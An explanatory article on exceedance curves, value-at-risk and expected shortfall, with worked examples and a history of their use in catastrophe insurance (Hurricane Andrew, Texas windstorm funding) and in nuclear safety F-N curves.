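# Exceedance curves, value-at-risk and expected shortfall as ways to report catastrophic risk, including risk from AI

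## Loss distributions and the numbers used to summarise them

Catastrophic risk is the risk of rare events that do very large harm, such as an earthquake under a city or the collapse of a big bank. Insurers, bank supervisors and safety regulators have to plan for such events, and over about a century they have developed a few ways to report how large the losses could be and how likely they are. An exceedance curve shows, for every size of loss, the chance that the loss will be larger. Value-at-risk and expected shortfall are single numbers that describe the far end of that curve. Researchers who model harm from artificial intelligence (AI) face the same reporting problem, and since 2025 a few have adopted these methods.

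Exceedance curves, value-at-risk and expected shortfall all start from a loss distribution, which gives the probability of each possible loss over one stated period, in one stated unit. For natural catastrophes, the distribution usually comes from a simulation. *What Is AAL?* (Sly and Ma, 2013) describes the method used by AIR Worldwide, a Boston firm that sells catastrophe models. A computer generates 10,000 or more imaginary years of storms or earthquakes, each a possible version of next year, and the model calculates how much a given set of properties would lose in each.

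Suppose such a model produces 10,000 years for one insurer. In 9,000 of them the loss is zero. In 900 the insurer loses $10 million, in 90 it loses $100 million, and in the last 10 it loses $10,000 million. The median, which is the loss in the middle when the years stand in order of size, is 0. The mean is the total divided by the number of years:

(900 × 10 + 90 × 100 + 10 × 10,000) / 10,000 = 118,000 / 10,000 = $11.8 million

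Insurers call this mean the average annual loss. The ten worst years supply $100,000 million of the $118,000 million total, or 85%.

The mean is useful for setting premiums and combining portfolios. An insurer that charges less than $11.8 million a year for this risk will lose money in the long run, and the means of two portfolios can be added together, which is true of hardly any other summary. But the mean is a poor description of what a year looks like. No year in the set loses $11.8 million, and 9,900 of the 10,000 lose less. Very different risks can also have similar means. Sly and Ma compare a ten-year hurricane catalogue with a ten-year earthquake catalogue for the same properties. The hurricanes average $36 million a year and the earthquakes $40 million. The hurricanes cause losses in eight of the ten years, never more than $99 million in a year, while the earthquakes cause none in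 eight years and then $250 million and $150 million in the other two.

A mean that depends heavily on rare years is also hard to estimate from past losses. In the example, an insurer with 30 years of records has a 97% chance (0.999^30) of having seen no $10,000 million year. A typical record contains three $10 million years and 27 years without loss, an average of $1 million a year, which is less than a tenth of the true mean.

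### The exceedance curve

An exceedance curve shows the shape of the loss distribution, which some summaries hide. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an article in the Casualty Actuarial Society's E-Forum, defines the curve as the probability that the loss is larger than x, for every x, or P(L > x), where L is the year's loss. In the example, the curve is a staircase with three steps.

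| Loss level x | Simulated years with a loss larger than x | Annual chance of a loss larger than x | Area under this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to just under $10 million | 1,000 | 10% | 10 × 0.10 = $1.0 million |
| $10 million to just under $100 million | 100 | 1% | 90 × 0.01 = $0.9 million |
| $100 million to just under $10,000 million | 10 | 0.1% | 9,900 × 0.001 = $9.9 million |
| $10,000 million and above | 0 | 0 | 0 |

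The areas add up to $11.8 million, the mean, and this is no accident of the numbers. Picture each simulated year as a thin horizontal strip, as long as its loss and 1/10,000 high, and stack the strips with the longest at the bottom. Above any point x, the height of the pile is the share of years whose loss reaches past x, which is the exceedance probability. The outline of the pile is therefore the curve. Its area is the sum of all the losses divided by 10,000, which is the mean. In symbols:

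mean of L = ∫ P(L > x) dx, from x = 0 to infinity

A reinsurer insures insurers, often by paying the part of a loss above some agreed level. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (Albrecher and Beirlant, 2025) gives the expected payment under such a contract as the area under the curve to the right of that level. In the example, a reinsurer that covered everything above $100 million a year would pay $9.9 million a year on average, but nothing in 999 years out of 1,000.

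The example has one loss figure per year. When several disasters can happen in a year, insurers draw one curve for the year's largest single loss and another for its total loss.

### Value-at-risk and expected shortfall

A quantile is the loss level that a stated share of years does not exceed; the median is the 50% quantile. Value-at-risk (VaR) is a quantile taken near the top of the distribution. For a level q such as 99.5%:

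VaR(q) = the smallest x for which P(L ≤ x) is at least q

Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, remark that the definition is "not really comprehensible when said with words", so the example is easier to follow. Losses are $10 million or less in 99% of years, which falls short of 99.5%, and $100 million or less in 99.9% of years, which is enough. The 99.5% VaR is therefore $100 million.

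Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss over the worst 1 − q of outcomes, here the worst 50 years of the 10,000. Ten of those lose $10,000 million. The other forty come from the $100 million group:

ES(99.5%) = (10 × 10,000 + 40 × 100) / 50 = 104,000 / 50 = $2,080 million

The general formula averages VaR over every level from q upwards:

ES(q) = 1/(1 − q) × ∫ VaR(u) du, from u = q to 1

The 90 years at $100 million are tied, and only 40 of them belong in the worst 50. Averaging all the years at or above VaR includes the whole group and gives $1,090 million, while averaging only the years strictly above VaR gives $10,000 million. Both averages are used as loose definitions of ES, and they match it for smooth distributions. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *Expected Shortfall*, handle ties by subtracting the surplus, so that the average always covers exactly the stated fraction. ES can also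 be calculated from the exceedance curve by dividing the area beyond VaR by 1 − q and adding the result to VaR, which here gives 100 + 9.9/0.005 = $2,080 million.

| Level q | VaR | ES |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $0 | $118 million |
| 99% | $10 million | $1,090 million |
| 99.5% | $100 million | $2,080 million |
| 99.9% | $100 million | $10,000 million |
| 99.95% | $10,000 million | $10,000 million |

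The 99.5% VaR is a practical figure, the amount of money that would have covered the loss in at least 99.5% of years. For the other years, it gives only a lower limit on the loss. If the ten worst years lost $100,000 million each instead of $10,000 million, the 99.5% VaR would still be $100 million, while ES would rise to $20,080 million. VaR can also jump as the level changes. With the original losses, it is $100 million at the 99.9% level and $10,000 million at any higher level, so a reader who sees only one level has no warning of the jump. ES changes continuously with the level, as Acerbi and Tasche prove in the 2002 paper. Its advocates also preferred it because of how risks combine across a bank.

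ES also has limitations. No year in the example has a loss close to $2,080 million, and a reader cannot tell from that figure alone that it averages forty bad years with ten ruinous ones. The ten ruinous years account for 96% of the figure, so an ES estimate can be no better than the modeller's knowledge of the very worst cases.

Dividing ES by the mean, or average annual loss, gives a quick measure of how lopsided a risk is. *FAQs about Average Annual Loss* (Sly and Ma, 2013) uses this ratio, with ES under its actuarial name, tail value-at-risk. In the example, the ratio at 99.5% is about 176. Multiplying it by the tail fraction, 0.005, gives the share of the expected loss that comes from the worst 0.5% of years, which is 88%.

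### Return periods

Engineers and insurers often express a small annual probability as a return period, which is one divided by the annual exceedance probability. A loss above $10 million has a 1% chance each year in the example, so its return period is 100 years. A loss above $100 million has a return period of 1,000 years, and the 99.5% VaR is the 200-year loss. (Hydrologists usually count floods that equal or exceed a level. The difference matters only where many outcomes are tied, as they are here.)

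The phrase invites a misreading, that a 100-year loss comes once a century on schedule and that a region which has just had one is safe for another 99 years. In USGS's *100 year flood* the US Geological Survey corrects exactly this. If the chance is 1% every year whatever happened the year before, the chance of at least one such loss in 30 years is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26%

and USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives that figure for a house in the 100-year flood zone over the life of a 30-year mortgage. Over a full century the chance is 63%, not 100%, and the chance of two or more is 26%. Real gaps are just as irregular. On the Embarras River in Illinois, in 98 years of records, the intervals between floods above the 10-year level ranged from 4 years to 28. The agency now encourages people to say "1-percent annual exceedance probability" instead. The calculation also assumes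 that the annual chance stays put, and dams or new buildings upstream can change it.

### Heavy tails

The tail of a loss distribution is the part that covers the largest losses. A tail is heavy if the exceedance probability falls more slowly than any exponential curve as losses grow. For most heavy-tailed distributions in practical use, a large total almost always comes from one enormous item rather than many moderate ones. *A measure for characterizing heavy-tailed networks* (2019) calls this the principle of a single big jump and gives the example of the yearly cost of cleaning up after natural disasters. If that cost follows such a distribution, the total for a very costly year is roughly the cost of that year's worst disaster. A finite list of losses has a largest entry, so it cannot strictly have a heavy tail, but the 10,000 years behave this way over their range. If any ten of them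 add up to more than $1,000 million, at least one must be a $10,000 million year.

The commonest heavy-tailed model is the power law, and its simplest form is the Pareto distribution:

P(L > x) = (θ/x)^α, for x of at least θ

Here θ is the smallest loss the model covers and α is the tail index. A loss ten times larger is a hundred times rarer when α = 2, but only ten times rarer when α = 1. When α = 1, each tenfold stretch of the horizontal axis, such as $1 million to $10 million or $10 million to $100 million, adds the same area under the curve, so the total area, and therefore the mean, is infinite. The mean is also infinite for every α below 1. ES is an average over the tail, so in these cases it is infinite at every level, while VaR stays finite. When α is just above 1, ES is finite but much larger than VaR. For a Pareto distribution, ES is α/(α − 1) times VaR, which is twice VaR at α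 = 2 and eleven times VaR at α = 1.1.

Some estimates of the tail index for real losses are below 1, where the mean is infinite. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, collect published estimates that include 0.6 to 1.5 for earthquake losses and about 0.7 for some windstorm losses. Albrecher and Beirlant report estimates of roughly 0.9 to 1.25 for marine liability claims and call the existence of a mean for these claims questionable.

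Chen and Wang accept that nobody can lose more money than exists, but argue that an infinite-mean model may still fit the data better, and that sample averages may not settle however many observations are added. Putting a ceiling on losses makes the mean finite, but the mean then depends heavily on the ceiling, which the modeller has to choose unless the data show where it is. With a tail index of 0.7, a ceiling ten times higher roughly doubles the mean. Albrecher and Beirlant find evidence of a ceiling in German flood losses from 1980 to 2013. The 15 largest years deviate from the power law, and they estimate a maximum loss of 0.28% of the value of the country's buildings.

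### Outcome variability and parameter uncertainty

So far the 10,000 years have stood for the truth. In practice someone chose the probabilities behind them, and may have chosen badly. Outcome variability is the spread of losses that would remain even if the model and all its numbers were exactly right. Parameter uncertainty is the spread that comes from not knowing those numbers. (Much of the literature calls the first aleatory and the second epistemic.)

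Two coins show the difference between chance and uncertainty about the odds. One is known to be fair. The other comes from a workshop where half the coins land heads 90% of the time and the other half 10%. On a single toss, both coins have a 50% chance of heads. But the fair coin gives ten heads in a row about once in a thousand attempts, while the workshop coin does so about 17% of the time, because any error about its bias repeats on every toss. Practice tosses reduce uncertainty about the bias, but not the randomness of the next toss, and each extra toss helps less. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes that going from 10 tosses to 1,000 cuts the uncertainty tenfold, while another 1,000 cuts it only by a factor of 1.41.

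The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) gives an example of the same effect for attacks or accidents. If an event has a 15% chance each year, the expected number of events in 20 years is 3, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If 15% is only a best guess, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the expected number is still 3 but its standard deviation rises to 2.5, so periods with very few or very many events become more likely.

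Suppose the insurer's annual chance of the $10,000 million loss is equally likely to be 0.02% or 0.18%. The average is 0.1%, so the blended curve for next year is the same as the one in the table above and doesn't show this uncertainty. The mean is $3.8 million if the chance is 0.02% and $19.8 million if it is 0.18%, and the 99.5% ES is $496 million or $3,664 million respectively. The 99.5% VaR is $100 million in both cases. Simulating a million years instead of 10,000 would not help to choose between them, because it would only reproduce more smoothly the probability the modeller entered.

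River engineers draw a band around the exceedance curve to show how uncertain they are about where it lies. For the Big Piney River in Missouri, USGS's *100-Year Flood*, a 2010 handout by Robert Holmes and Karen Dinicola, estimates the 100-year flood at 44,300 cubic feet per second, with a 90% confidence interval from 36,600 to 56,400. The curve itself describes how floods vary from year to year.

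The division between chance and missing knowledge affects what to do next. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) advises that when missing knowledge makes a decision hard, it may be worth waiting for further research, though it warns that research can also raise new doubts and widen the range. The division also depends on the model. A coin toss counts as pure chance only for someone who cannot measure the throw. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that anyone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the face better than chance, so part of the uncertainty that had counted as chance would count as missing knowledge.

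## Insurance from the 1900s to the 1990s: maximum loss estimates and catastrophe models

### Maximum loss in fire underwriting

Fire underwriters, who decide which buildings an insurer covers and for how much, began to make two estimates of a building's worst loss in the early 1900s, long before anyone drew exceedance curves for insurers. The probable maximum loss (PML) was the largest loss likely from one fire if sprinklers, fire doors and other protection worked, and the maximum foreseeable loss was the largest likely if they failed. According to the documentation of aggregate, an actuarial software package, the PML for a large office building might be four to six floors and the maximum foreseeable loss everything within the four walls.

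The PML helped an insurer decide how much of a risk to keep and how much to pass to reinsurers. But underwriters did not attach a probability to it or agree on what it meant. In *Is “Probable Maximum Loss” (PML) a Useful Concept?*, McGuinness (1969) reported that he had collected definitions from more than a hundred underwriters and executives over four years, and that no two fully agreed. He wrote that several insurers had learned how costly this vagueness could be from the 1960s fires at an oil refinery in Lake Charles, Louisiana, and at McCormick Place in Chicago.

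McGuinness proposed defining the PML as the share of a property's value that the loss would not exceed in a stated proportion of cases. If that proportion is 99%, the PML is a 99% quantile, the kind of number banks later called value-at-risk. To calculate it, an insurer would group past claims by building type and peril, express each claim as a percentage of the insured amount, and find the percentage that 99% of claims did not exceed. This gave a probability per claim but did not estimate how often claims would occur. At the time, insurers collected the necessary data only for dwellings.

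His method helped little with disasters that damage thousands of properties at once. Underwriters used PML for such disasters "very little and with extreme imprecision", although McGuinness thought this was potentially its most important use.

### Simulation and Hurricane Andrew

Past losses are a poor guide to future losses from hurricanes and earthquakes because severe events are rare and the towns in their path change between them. Clark (1986), in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management*, gave the example of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, which caused losses of $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars. Some estimates of the losses from a repeat in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion. Most of the increase came from the city's growth rather than from inflation.

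Karen Clark's solution was to simulate storms and calculate the losses from them. Others had already calculated what past disasters would do to present buildings. *Insurance and the Natural Hazards*, for example, estimated the damage that 170 years of recorded earthquakes would do to 625,000 dwellings around San Francisco. Clark's program instead generated storms that had never happened. She used weather records for 1900 to 1985 to fit probability distributions for the number of hurricanes in a year and for each one's landfall location, central pressure, size, speed and direction. For each of 2,000 simulated years, the program drew values from these distributions, calculated the wind in every affected ZIP code, and applied damage factors to the insured property there.

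For a hypothetical company with $7.2 billion of insured property, the mean loss was $9.0 million a year. The 10-year loss was $24.2 million, the 20-year loss $44.8 million and the 100-year loss $117.9 million, or 13 times the mean. Clark acknowledged that such figures were hard to check. A modeller could compare simulated storms with real ones, and sometimes compare the damage estimate for a past storm with the claims, but had no actual data with which to compare the loss distribution itself.

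In 1987 Clark founded Applied Insurance Research (AIR), the first company to sell catastrophe models. Its 30 or so clients were mostly reinsurers in London. Many insurers still estimated their catastrophe losses with rules of thumb based on premiums, as Clark recalled in Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022). In 1989 Hugo became the costliest hurricane up to that time, at about $4 billion. Even after Hugo, the industry put its PML for a hurricane anywhere on the coast at $7 billion, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Are Insurers Prepared for Hurricane Andrew II* (2016).

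Hurricane Andrew came ashore south of Miami on August 24, 1992. Within hours AIR estimated that insured losses could reach $13 billion, and Clark faxed the figure to clients. She told Insurance Journal in *‘The Phones Started Ringing Right Away’* (2022) that one client bet her five pounds the total would stay below $6 billion. In early September the Los Angeles Times (1992) was still reporting an estimate of $7.3 billion for Florida. ISO, which compiles the industry's loss figures, put the final total at $15.5 billion. At least 11 insurers failed, and Insurance Journal's *Viewpoint* (2026) cites another count of 16 over two years.

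AIR's estimate was 16% too low, while the industry's PML was less than half the actual loss. AIR's result was impressive, but it tested only the wind calculation, the damage factors and the property values, because the storm's track and strength were already known. A PML also depends on how often such storms occur, and a single storm provides very little evidence about that.

Clark also thought the industry was wrong about frequency. In *Hurricane Andrew's Message to Insurers*, Clark (1992) argued that Andrew was neither a freak storm nor the "Big One". Its winds were about as strong as those of Hugo, which hit South Carolina, but Andrew hit a county with more than half as many people as that entire state. She later estimated that a landfall 50 miles further north would have cost insurers about $60 billion.

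Insurers and reinsurers widely adopted the models after Andrew. New reinsurance companies opened in Bermuda from 1993, and Florida set up a state fund to reinsure hurricane losses. AIR is now part of the data company Verisk, and its main rival, RMS, is part of Moody's. Both estimate that a repeat of Andrew on the same track today would cost insurers roughly $100 billion, while Clark's current firm, Karen Clark & Company, estimates $70 billion.

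### The steps of a catastrophe model

Modern catastrophe models have much the same structure as Clark's program. Lloyd's Market Association's *Catastrophe Modelling Guidance for Non-Catastrophe Modellers* (2013) explains their parts for underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market.

The modelling firm first builds an event catalogue, a fixed list of imaginary hurricanes or earthquakes. Every user runs the same events, so results for different portfolios are comparable. The user supplies the exposure data, which must include the location and insured value of each property and may include its construction, age and roof type. For each event, the hazard module calculates the wind speed or ground shaking at each location. The vulnerability module converts that intensity into a damage ratio, the fraction of the property's value lost, using curves from engineering studies and past claims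 that differ between, for example, concrete buildings and timber houses.

The financial module then applies deductibles, policy limits and reinsurance to each event separately, because these terms take effect at particular loss amounts. The Lloyd's guide gives the example of nine years without loss and one year with a loss of $100 million, which is a mean of $10 million a year. A policy that covers the part of any loss above $20 million, up to a limit of $20 million, pays out in full one year in ten, at an average cost of $2 million a year. If an insurer looked only at the mean loss, the policy could seem safe, because the mean is below $20 million.

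The result is a table of losses, which comes in two common forms. In *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results*, Homer and Li (2017) describe both. An event loss table, the form RMS uses, has one row per event, with its annual rate, its average loss and the spread around that average. A year-event loss table, the form AIR uses, lists simulated years and the events in each, like a history book of years that never happened. Their small example has four years:

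| Simulated year | Event losses | Largest event | Year's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 500 and 300 | 500 | 800 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Ranking each year's largest event loss gives the occurrence exceedance curve, and ranking each year's total loss gives the aggregate exceedance curve. The probability at each point is the rank divided by the number of years. Verisk gives the example of a 10,000-year catalogue, in which the 40th largest loss has an annual exceedance probability of 0.4% and is therefore the 250-year loss.

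Catastrophe modellers reused the old term PML to mean the loss at a chosen return period on one of these curves. For example, the rating agency AM Best asks insurers for the 100-year occurrence PML for wind and the 250-year occurrence PML for earthquakes. The new definition included the probability that McGuinness had found missing, but some of the confusion remained. Homer and Li warn that PML usually refers to the occurrence curve, sometimes to the aggregate curve, and sometimes to an intuitive idea of a large loss.

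### Occurrence and aggregate curves

If events happen independently and at a constant average rate, the occurrence curve follows from the event loss table by a short formula. Let r(x) be the combined annual rate of all events that cost more than x. The number of such events in a year then has a Poisson distribution with mean r(x), and the chance of having none is e^(−r(x)). The year's largest loss exceeds x whenever there is at least one, so

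P(largest loss > x) = 1 − e^(−r(x))

For example, a table might list two events. Event A has a rate of 0.02 a year and costs $500 million, and event B has a rate of 0.05 a year and costs $300 million. Only A costs more than $400 million, so the chance that the year's largest loss exceeds $400 million is 1 − e^(−0.02) = 1.98%.

The year's total can exceed $400 million in another way, because two Bs cost $600 million. The chance of two or more Bs is 1 − e^(−0.05) × (1 + 0.05) = 0.121%. This counts only in years without an A, since years with an A are already included:

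P(total > $400 million) = 1.980% + 98.02% × 0.121% = 2.10%

The same reasoning at other loss levels gives both curves.

| Loss level x | Chance that the largest event exceeds x | Chance that the year's total exceeds x |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to just under $300 million | 6.76% | 6.76% |
| $300 million to just under $500 million | 1.98% | 2.10% |
| $500 million to just under $600 million | 0 | 0.23% |
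| $600 million to just under $800 million | 0 | 0.12% |
| $800 million and above | 0 | 0.02% or less |

The average annual loss is 0.02 × 500 + 0.05 × 300 = $25 million, which is also the area under the aggregate curve. The area under the occurrence curve is slightly smaller, $24.2 million, because that curve counts only the largest loss in each year.

The two curves are close together at $400 million but give very different 50-year PMLs. On the occurrence curve, the chance of exceeding $300 million is 1.98%, just under 2%, so the 50-year PML is $300 million. On the aggregate curve, it is 2.10%, just over 2%, so the 50-year PML is $500 million. Real tables have thousands of events and much smaller steps, but the choice of curve still matters when several events in a year are likely. An insurer needs the occurrence curve if its reinsurance covers single events, and the aggregate curve if it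 covers total losses over the year.

The aggregate curve is harder to calculate because it depends on combinations of events. With n independent losses, the chance that the largest is at most x is F(x)^n, where F(x) is the chance that one loss is at most x. The chance that their sum is at most x has no such shortcut. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* builds it up one loss at a time, by an operation called convolution:

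F_n(x) = ∫ F_(n−1)(x − y) f(y) dy, from y = 0 to x

Here f is the probability density of a single loss. The formula averages, over every possible size y of the last loss, the probability that the other n − 1 losses total at most x − y. Averaging again over the possible numbers of events gives the curve. Simulation avoids these integrals by adding up the losses in each simulated year. It also works when events are not independent. Clark's hurricane counts, for example, fitted a negative binomial distribution, in which years with very many or very few hurricanes are more common than in a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

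For heavy-tailed losses, the occurrence and aggregate curves converge at long return periods, because a single event then makes up nearly all of the year's total. According to the documentation for `aggregate`, the aggregate figures at those return periods contain no more information than the occurrence figures.

### Why PMLs of separate regions cannot be added

Suppose event A can strike only Florida and event B only Texas, and one insurer has a branch in each state. The Florida branch has no loss in 98.02% of years, so its 50-year PML is zero. The Texas branch has a 50-year PML of $300 million. The two branches' PMLs add up to $300 million, but the whole company's 50-year aggregate PML is $500 million, as in the table.

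More often the sum is too high. Verisk gives an example with two zones, one in Florida and one in Texas and Louisiana (in millions of dollars):

| | Average annual loss | 20-year loss | 100-year loss | 1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 37.70 | 85.5 | 870.5 | 4,687.9 |
| Texas and Louisiana | 9.75 | 39.0 | 110.6 | 442.8 |
| Sum of the two | 47.45 | 124.5 | 981.1 | 5,130.8 |
| Actual combined loss | 47.45 | 126.0 | 901.7 | 4,692.8 |

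At return periods of 100 and 1,000 years, the combined loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses, because Florida and Texas seldom have extreme losses in the same simulated year. At 20 years it is slightly larger. Only the averages add up exactly, since an average over all years doesn't depend on which losses occur in the same year.

To combine two portfolios correctly, a modeller adds their losses within each simulated year and then ranks the totals. The two full exceedance curves are not enough for this, because a curve does not show which loss came from which year. An insurer that expects to merge, split or reinsure its business therefore needs to keep the loss tables for each simulated year.

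### Clark's criticism and the case for the full curve

By 2015 the 100-year PML had become the main catastrophe figure for senior managers, rating agencies and regulators, partly because it was easy to read off the curve. Clark, who had spent years promoting exceedance curves, now wrote that the curves, and PMLs in particular, give "only a partial picture" of a company's large losses. Boards had informal limits on what they were willing to lose, but the PML did not help them monitor those limits. In a speech reported in Artemis' *Catastrophe model gaps an opportunity for reinsurance and ILS* (2015), she said that the PML "is not a useful number" and that PMLs are highly volatile.

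She also complained that people often call the 100-year PML the "100-year event". The loss from a storm depends on its path as well as its strength. The Lloyd's guide notes that a rare Category 5 hurricane that skims the coast can cost far less than a more common Category 3 that moves inland.

Clark proposed reporting return-period events alongside the PML. These events are defined by the probability of the hazard, such as a given wind strength, instead of the probability of the loss. Suppose, for example, that a storm of a certain strength has a 1% chance each year of hitting a coast and is equally likely to land at any of ten places. An insurer would lose $100 million at nine of them and $1,000 million at the tenth, where it has sold most of its policies. If it faces no other losses, its 200-year PML is $100 million, because the chance of losing more is only 0.1% a year. Listing the insurer's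 loss from this 100-year storm at each landfall would show the $1,000 million loss and where it would happen.

The list has its own weakness, because the 1% is the probability of the storm, not of any loss on the list. A reader could easily mistake the $1,000 million for a 100-year loss when it is a 1,000-year loss. The Lloyd's guide rejects the idea of an "n-year event" because many different events can produce the same loss. Such a list works better as an addition to the curve than as a replacement, and Clark presented it that way.

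Clark's example of a partial picture is also a reason to keep the full curve. The curve in her made-up case includes the $1,000 million loss, at a probability of 0.1%, and readers miss it only because they are shown a single point. With the full curve, a reinsurer can price any slice of the losses, and a board can look at whichever return period it cares about. Reporting the full curve takes no extra modeling, since the model has to produce it before anyone can read a PML from it. In her 2022 article, Clark still called the exceedance curve the most valuable output of a catastrophe model.

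### Four models of one Texas portfolio

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA) insures property on the Texas coast against wind and hail. TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* gives the results of four commercial models for the same 292,858 structures, as insured on November 30, 2025. With hurricane frequencies set to the long-term average, the aggregate losses are as follows, in billions of dollars:

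| | Verisk | RMS | Impact Forecasting | Cotality | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.57 |
| 50-year loss | 4.65 | 3.86 | 3.35 | 3.24 | 1.44 |
| 100-year loss | 7.75 | 6.33 | 5.39 | 5.40 | 1.44 |
| 250-year loss | 12.25 | 10.53 | 9.17 | 8.72 | 1.40 |
| 1,000-year loss | 21.89 | 20.22 | 15.45 | 13.94 | 1.57 |

The highest figure is about one and a half times the lowest, even though this is one of the best-studied perils in the world. The average annual loss is no more certain than the 100-year loss. The figures also change when the models are updated, as both were between November 2024 and November 2025. Over that period, the association's insured limits grew by 12%, while Verisk's estimate of the average annual loss rose by 20% and Cotality's by 0.4%.

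The models rank differently at longer return periods. *2026 Funding* (Murphy, 2025), a memo to the association with slides by the broker Aon, includes losses for return periods up to 10,000 years, based on the 2024 portfolio. Verisk's model gives the highest 1,000-year loss, $20.1 billion, but its 10,000-year loss of $27.2 billion ranks third, behind RMS with $33.6 billion and Impact Forecasting with $31.1 billion. Verisk's 5,000-year loss is $27.1 billion, so its curve is almost flat between 5,000 and 10,000 years. In a 10,000-year catalogue, the 10,000-year loss is the loss in the worst year. RMS calculates its curve mathematically and can extend it past a million years, although the Lloyd's guide advises placing very little confidence in figures for such long return periods.

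Aon's slides also show one source of the disagreement. In one model, a gust of 170 miles per hour strikes somewhere in the association's territory every 20 years on average, and in another every 134 years. The record from 1900 to 2024 contains two or three such storms, too few to determine which estimate is right.

Comparisons with actual losses also raise doubts about the models. For the hurricanes that struck the United States from 2017 to 2022, Aon found that insurers' losses were 1.4 times the estimate from a blend of three models. Part of the gap is the cost of handling claims and other items that the models leave out. If Hurricane Ike, which hit Texas in 2008, were repeated, the association would lose $1.6 billion according to the Verisk model and $1.1 billion according to the RMS model. Aon puts the actual loss at $4.2 billion in 2025 prices. For Hurricane Harvey in 2017, the adjusted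 loss of $2.0 billion is between the two models' figures.

These differences affect how much funding the association must hold, because Texas law requires it to have at least enough to cover its 50-year PML. The board therefore has to combine the four models' estimates into one figure. For 2026 it gave the highest and lowest estimates a weight of 20% each and the middle two 30% each. The result was $3.74 billion, according to a filing with the Texas Department of Insurance. Adding 15% for the cost of handling claims brings that to the $4.3 billion that TWIA (2026) announced in February. The association planned to meet it with $2 billion from its own funding sources and $2.28 billion of reinsurance.

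The board has changed the weights every year since 2021. With the 2025 weights, half on Impact Forecasting and a quarter each on RMS and Cotality, the same model results would have given a requirement of $3.97 billion. With the 2021 weights, half on RMS and half on Verisk, it would have been $4.90 billion. The choice of return period affects the requirement even more. Until 2025 the law required the 100-year PML, which would have been about $7.1 billion for 2026 with the same models and weighting rule. By changing the return period, the legislature cut the requirement by about 40% without any change in the estimated risk.

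The association averages the models' dollar amounts at a fixed return period, which Homer and Li describe as common practice. Averaging the probabilities at a fixed loss instead can give a very different answer. Suppose one model gives a $1,000 million loss an annual chance of 4%, another gives it 1%, and neither includes any other losses. Their 50-year PMLs are $1,000 million and zero, which average to $500 million, a loss that neither model contains. Averaging the probabilities gives a 2.5% annual chance of losing $1,000 million, so the 50-year PML is $1,000 million.

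Aon's slides report both the PML and expected shortfall. For the 2024 portfolio, with hurricane frequencies adjusted to recent conditions, the Verisk model gives a 50-year PML of $4.5 billion and an expected shortfall of $9.4 billion. Expected shortfall is close to twice the PML in all four models. If an association had exactly enough money to cover its 50-year PML, its losses in the years when that money ran out would average about twice what it had.

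Other insurers use the curves for similar purposes. The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, which is run by the state, reports its PMLs and how it would pay for them each year, most recently in its *Annual Report of Aggregate Net Probable Maximum Losses* (2026). Capital rules in Europe refer to the 200-year loss, and modelling firms have extended the method to terrorism and cyberattacks. Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes average $171 billion a year worldwide. The report warns insurers against cutting prices after a year without a hurricane landfall, because one quiet year carries little information compared with a catalogue of 100,000 years.

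## Nuclear and industrial safety from 1967: curves of deaths against frequency

Engineers who studied reactor accidents at first estimated the worst case without its probability, as fire underwriters had. WASH-740, an American report of 1957, estimated an upper limit on the harm that a large accident could do. Experts at the time did not think it possible to estimate how likely such an accident was, according to *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

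### Farmer's line

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, a British safety specialist, proposed to a symposium of the International Atomic Energy Agency that regulators estimate the frequency of each possible accident and compare it with a limit that depended on the accident's size. Griesmeyer and Okrent describe his chart in *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*. The horizontal axis showed the size of the release in curies of iodine-131, one of the most important radioactive substances to escape in a reactor accident, and the vertical axis showed the yearly frequency. Farmer drew the limit as a line, and any accident above it was unacceptable.

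Both axes were logarithmic, so each equal step multiplied the value by ten. The line had a slope of −1.5, so a release ten times larger had to be about 32 times rarer (10^1.5). Farmer also proposed an overall target of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year). He expected only a few accidents to lie near the line, and those few to account for most of the deaths.

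Later British papers redrew the line with a slope of −1. Analysts then added up a reactor's total risk by assuming one accident in each tenfold range of release, up to some largest release. With a slope of −1, every range contributes the same expected harm, so the total keeps growing as the largest release grows. With Farmer's original slope, each range contributes about a third as much as the one before, and all later ranges together contribute less than half as much as the first.

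Because the line used curies, it did not reflect how many people lived near the reactor. At the same symposium, Adams and Stone of Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board instead proposed limiting each neighbour's added risk of death to about 1 in 100,000 a year. They thought estimates of total casualties were too uncertain to help choose between sites.

### The Reactor Safety Study

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, reported the severity of accidents in deaths rather than curies. Its main results were F-N curves, which give, for each number N, the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. An F-N curve is therefore an exceedance curve for deaths.

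Because no commercial American reactor had yet had a serious release, Norman Rasmussen's team had to base its estimates on the failure rates of parts. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system then works or fails. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to the pump failures, valve failures and human errors that could cause it. Together, the trees gave a frequency for each size of release. A computer then calculated the deaths for 140,000 combinations of releases, weather records and census data.

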